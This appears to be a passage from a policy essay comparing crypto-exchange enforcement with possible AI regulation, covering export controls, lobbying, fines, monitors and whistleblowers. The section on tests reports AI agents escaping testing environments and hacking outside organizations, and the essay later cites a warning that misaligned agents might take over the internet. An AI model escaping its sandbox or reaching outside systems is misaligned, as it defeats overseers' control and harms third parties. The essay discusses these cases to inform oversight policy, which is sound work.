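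Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter with the government's help. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about ways to bypass those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned on July 1.

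On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without waiting for an order. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group friendlier to the administration's aims, also concluded that the voluntary program had become involuntary preapproval.

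Both companies complied promptly, and at some cost. Anthropic cut off its best product within hours, but defying an export-control order would have exposed it to criminal penalties, so its quick compliance is better evidence of the government's power than of the company's attitude. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry now wanted Biden-style regulation back.

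The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. In October Conner wrote that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers cannot show the public that they are following the framework while it remains secret.

### AI agents break out of their tests

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped a testing environment through a software vulnerability and reached the internet. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), state attorneys general accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. They cited a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said the company had not noticed for a week. At the end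 of July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organizations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

The attorneys general said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They did not rely on an AI safety law. Neither did Florida when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General accused them of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk.

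In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organization in the EU. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

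The legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had disputed the act's reach in October because both incidents happened in tests. If the lawyers are right, the European rules are weakest at the stage where the known failures occurred. California's law covers risks from internal use, but its definition of an incident may be too narrow to have required a report. A company can still be fined just for giving a misleading answer to the Commission's requests for information.

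### Money and lobbying on both sides

AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California Assembly. Three other trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

Opponents of state laws then turned to elections. The campaign group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a single national standard in place of state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. After the November elections, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and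 the pro-safety groups well, though AI seemed to have decided few races.

Employees went further than most of their employers. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

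The confidential draft Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, was more cautious. Under it, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

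In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. These proposals are stricter than the leaked draft, but an essay commits a company to less than bill text does.

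Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Large developers can afford assessments that might burden a smaller competitor. But the proposed wait would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to delay. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but an AI safety law would still need Trump's signature.

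## How far the crypto record applies to AI

Writers have compared AI with crypto since at least 2023, usually to guess how governments would treat AI. A CoinDesk opinion piece reposted by cryptonewz (2023) told AI companies to look at Washington's approach to crypto to see what was coming. Vermaak (2024), in *United States of AI*, took the crypto years as a warning that the United States could fall behind in AI without smart rules. Wheeler (2026), in *Regulating tech companies like banks*, proposed extending FinCEN's model to AI providers. These comparisons do not settle whether AI developers would respond to enforcement as the exchanges did. The predictions that follow are inferences from the exchanges' record unless attributed to a named source.

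### What the two industries share

A developer with hundreds of millions of users can bargain with a regulator much as Binance could. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains from growing so large that the government would fear a stock market crash if it withdrew support. Size doesn't protect every product. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, they had been out for three days, so few customers depended on them. An order against ChatGPT would be much harder to sustain. Settling with prosecutors doesn't end this influence. PYMNTS's *Crypto Lobbies for Looser Rules as Stolen Billions Disappear* (2026) describes crypto giants still pressing Washington to loosen the rules.

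Identity checks drive away some of an exchange's customers, and safety work slows AI developers down. Anthropic disclosed a training delay in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models in September, according to the industry newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A control that costs money is better evidence than a published framework, so these delays count in the companies' favor, though outsiders have little beyond the companies' word for what they gave up. Competition also discourages safety measures. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames it for Anthropic's decision to abandon a safety guarantee covering new models.

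Outsiders could not see that Binance was filing no suspicious activity reports, and AI incidents can also stay hidden. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, because the EU's reporting duty depends on one definition. Binance could not cite such uncertainty, because FinCEN had spelled out what exchanges had to report.

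Rivals can also gain when only one company is careful, as they did when BitMEX began checking identities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to only one step by itself, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and left limits on the speed of development to coordination among companies and governments. He also believes in a "race to the top". In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said rivals became interested in Anthropic's safety practices after job candidates turned the rivals down because of those practices. The exchanges offer little support for such a race, since Binance began checking new customers a full year after BitMEX did. It is more plausible in AI, where companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's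 recruiting.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Binance, BitMEX, KuCoin and OKX all broke written law, which makes them a skewed sample. Founders willing to ignore FinCEN were probably more defiant than most, so the crypto cases likely overstate how hard AI developers will resist oversight. The developers' conduct before 2025 doesn't prove that they are more compliant, because there was hardly any safety law for them to break.

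The leading American developers are also easier for regulators to reach. Binance went years without a headquarters, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have theirs in the United States. They also need enormous numbers of specialized chips to train a frontier model. Anthropic shut off two models within hours of receiving an order, but no agency ever managed to shut down Binance's main exchange. Regulators could also go through the cloud companies that supply the computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could oversee AI models in use, discusses proposals that cloud companies verify their customers as banks do.

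Several developers say they want regulation, and the advocacy group ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law. But FTX asked for rules too, and Duke University's *The Crypto Industry Wants America to Become the Bahamas* (2026) says the exchange sought out and promoted the Bahamian framework it operated under. Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* advises AI companies to propose standards that, ideally, only their own product meets. Some of the new support for regulation may only reflect a wish for predictability. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

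The terms of a request for oversight are therefore more informative than the fact that a company made one. Amodei's November proposals would let the government block a training run, leave states free to set stricter rules, and keep companies liable in court, all of which could hurt Anthropic. On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh points out that they named no government role and no enforcement. The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September was weaker still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covered internal controls, audits and board oversight but was voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

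Proof is harder to get in AI than in crypto. Reporters could trace Huione's money to Binance and OKX using public data. Evidence about a model is easier to dispute. Anthropic did so in June, when it said weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that such tests can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous. Judging the whole system may require access to its instructions, permissions and logs, and a serious risk might appear only in circumstances the testers never tried. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (凤凰网, 2026) summarizes the CNBC report in Chinese.

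Money is also easier to recover than lives. After thieves robbed Binance in October 2026, crypto firms froze about half of the money before it could be laundered, according to early estimates cited in Fischer's *Learning the Hard Way* (2026). Amodei warned in his September essay that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast may be wrong, but no developer could pay for harm on that scale, and no payment could undo a deadly pandemic. Every American crypto settlement came after the harm, so the exchanges' record provides the least evidence about the preventive tools that matter most for the worst AI risks.

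### What each enforcement tool would probably do

| Tool | Likely effect on AI developers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Small, at today's maximums | Moderate |
| Personal liability | Faster action on clearly written duties | Low |
| Outside monitors | Fewer violations while the monitors are there | Moderate |
| Market access | Quick obedience to the order, uncertain change afterward | High for speed, low for the rest |
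| Licensing | Better results on whatever the regulator tests | Moderate |

**Fines.** Suppose OpenAI could release a model a week early by skipping a safety check. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $960 million a week, so raising that week's revenue by about 0.1% would cover California's maximum fine of $1 million. The EU's maximum of roughly $1.5 billion is a more serious threat. But if OpenAI thought it had a one-in-five chance of paying that fine, the expected cost would be $300 million, or about two days' revenue.

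Larger fines would help most if regulators could impose them before anyone was hurt. Wheeler argues that FinCEN's model allows this because failing to have a working program is an offense even if nobody has been harmed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly recommended regulating a frontier developer's procedures and activities instead of concentrating on each model. An agency could then fine a company for missing tests or unfiled reports without proving that a model was dangerous. Wheeler would apply the rule to how customers use AI, since nobody knows how to write a rule for "safe training". Such a rule would have missed the breakouts of July 2026, which happened during the companies' own tests. He also concedes that banks file defensive reports nobody reads, and an AI agency could be overwhelmed by similar reports.

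**Personal liability.** The charges against BitMEX's founders sped up its identity checks. An AI executive would probably act just as fast on a duty with a deadline, such as reporting an incident within 15 days. But deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes judgment, and an honest executive can get it wrong. Prosecutors convicted Zhao with the help of messages showing what Binance's managers knew, and they would need similar records and a clear duty for an AI case. The threat of prison might lead staff to write less down. Confidence in this comparison is low because the founders received light sentences and were later pardoned.

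**Outside monitors.** Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but they have less power than bank examiners and, in one respect, more freedom than Binance's monitors:

| | Bank examiners | FinCEN's monitor at Binance | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them | Government | FinCEN, from Binance's candidates | Anthropic, which made the commitment voluntarily |
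| Power | Can stop a business line, limit growth, change managers or close the bank | Makes recommendations, with disputes going to FinCEN | Investigate and report, with no veto |
| Publication | Mostly confidential | Confidential unless FinCEN publishes | Can publish findings with limited redactions |

Julie Andersen Hill, a bank-supervision scholar and law school dean at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that if evaluators lack such powers, "I don't know what they're doing". She said they look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Her criticism is fair, but publication matters more than she allowed, because Binance's monitors could have found serious problems since 2024 without the public learning of them.

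The companies that Gallo and colleagues studied relapsed once their monitors left, so AI evaluators should stay permanently. Someone other than the developer should appoint them and act on their findings. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* suggests borrowing from FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Other work draws on the rules for preventing financial crises. For example, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) sets out an early warning and response system for frontier AI.

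**Market access.** India's block on Binance and the June order to Anthropic both got quick results. The firmest prediction is therefore that developers will obey quickly, at least while the market is large and the company sells through its own servers. Lasting change would also require a published way to regain access. ACAMS Today's *Borderless Cryptocurrency, Borderless Regulation*, a trade article for money-laundering specialists, argues that countries should exclude only firms that have demonstrably broken their duties, and should give them notice and a chance to contest the decision in court. Anthropic got none of this in June. A company that doesn't know what it did wrong can satisfy officials for the moment but can't learn much about what to change.

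Going by Uber's record in London and FTX's in Japan, an AI license would improve whatever the regulator measured. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework that would require a government evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model. A developer could release the model anyway if the evaluation ran past a deadline. How well such a system worked would depend on the agency's staffing. A release license would also come too late to prevent accidents during training or testing, which is a good argument for Amodei's proposal to let the government stop a training run.

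### Staff who raise concerns

The dispute over Binance's investigators matters more for AI than for crypto, because an unsafe training run leaves no public record like a blockchain for outsiders to trace. Employees may be the only people who know that a test failed or that a manager ignored it. 凤凰网 mentions a researcher, Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were racing toward systems they might not be able to control. Resigning is a poor way to report safety problems, because the person who knows the most loses access to the evidence.

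The Binance dispute is about why the company dismissed the employees, and California's SB 53 has a useful rule for such disputes. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the AI developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have no claim. Large developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

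Ansari draws on work recommending that AI follow aviation in separating incident reports from legal liability and having an independent body investigate. This would encourage honest reports of accidents. Extending the protection to deliberate concealment would be a mistake, because Binance's managers could then have gained immunity by reporting late.

None of this would have settled the Binance dispute by itself, because nobody outside the company has seen the personnel files. For the protection to work, monitors or evaluators would need access to such files and a duty to investigate any firing of a safety employee.

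### Development could move abroad or into the open

David Sacks has argued that the United States could lose its narrow lead over China by regulating AI too heavily, according to BanklessTimes' *David Sacks* (2026). Crypto executives similarly told American lawmakers in December 2021 that draconian rules would drive firms overseas (Taipei Times, 2021). Most exchange activity was already offshore by then, and the exchanges later applied for licenses in the countries where their customers lived. Inkstick's *The Slow and Steady Regulation of Cryptocurrency* credits international cooperation through the Financial Action Task Force with getting exchanges to register and screen customers, though governments still struggle to enforce other standards.

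AI developers would find it harder to move offshore than crypto exchanges did, but their customers might be able to avoid oversight even if the developers stay. Ansari warns that a company can run a finished model from another country, and that customers can run an openly released model on their own computers with no company monitoring its use. Ansari rated 20 methods of overseeing models in use and judged none adequate against a capable state running its own systems. Wheeler is less worried because the most powerful open models still need a hosting company. That is true for now, but Ansari expects consumer machines to run increasingly capable models.

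The objection is strongest for open models. Police could seize Garantex's servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Strict American rules might therefore send some users to models from countries with looser rules. The American rules would still cover the few companies training the most capable systems, where a serious accident is most likely to begin. The more a rule depends on a developer's own servers, the more it needs agreements with other governments.

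### Rules can come too early

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explains why Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency rules. It argues that nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so legislation could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. This argument is convenient for a company that was growing quickly at the time, but the crypto record partly supports it. The rules that lasted were broad. FinCEN's 2013 guidance already covered Binance when it opened, whereas the SEC spent years in court over rules written for the stock market.

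California's law could suffer the second fate because it selects models by the computing power used to train them. Ansari points out that a model trained with a hundredth as much might match a larger one by using more when it answers. A threshold like this may be a reasonable way to choose which developers to examine, but it shouldn't be used to judge whether they are safe.

Other critics say early rules protect the companies that ask for them. The investor Bill Gurley described how Verizon and Comcast lobbied for Pennsylvania laws that shielded them from small rivals, then turned to Altman's call for AI regulation (Fortune (2023)). Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote in Hardcore Software's *Regulatory Capture* that a well-positioned company begging for rules is attempting capture. Hill said constant supervision favors big banks that can absorb the cost. But waiting also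 protects incumbents, as Binance's lead showed. California exempts small developers from its heaviest duties. Such an exemption answers much of the complaint, provided it ends when a small company builds a dangerous model.

### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Crypto exchanges may be the wrong comparison because they handle money, whereas a bad AI model could kill people. Amodei prefers to compare AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, and thinks the most powerful systems may later look more like nuclear materials. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its approval scheme for frontier AI on the American aviation and drug regulators, which examine a product before the public can use it. Ansari compares AI with bank monitoring, drug surveillance and aviation reporting, and concludes that none is an exact match.

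| Industry | Useful for | Poor fit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto exchanges | How companies act after growing without oversight | Losses are mostly financial |
| Aviation | Approving designs and learning from accidents | Engineers agree on far more of the safety tests |
| Medicines | Testing before sale and tracking harm afterward | Approval typically takes 7 to 8 years, by Amodei's figure |
| Nuclear power | Controlling dangerous materials | Anyone can copy a published model |

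Approval before use is the better model for irreversible harms, and the crypto record shows why regulators should adopt it soon. European officials considering Binance's application had to take its existing customers into account, while a regulator deciding on an unreleased product does not.

The American drug industry also grew first and later came under strict approval. Until 1938, drug makers could sell new products without proving them safe. In 1937, a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, without testing it for toxicity, and it killed about 100 people, many of them children. Congress could require a safety test because scientists already knew how to do one, whereas evaluators are still working out how to test for the worst AI risks.
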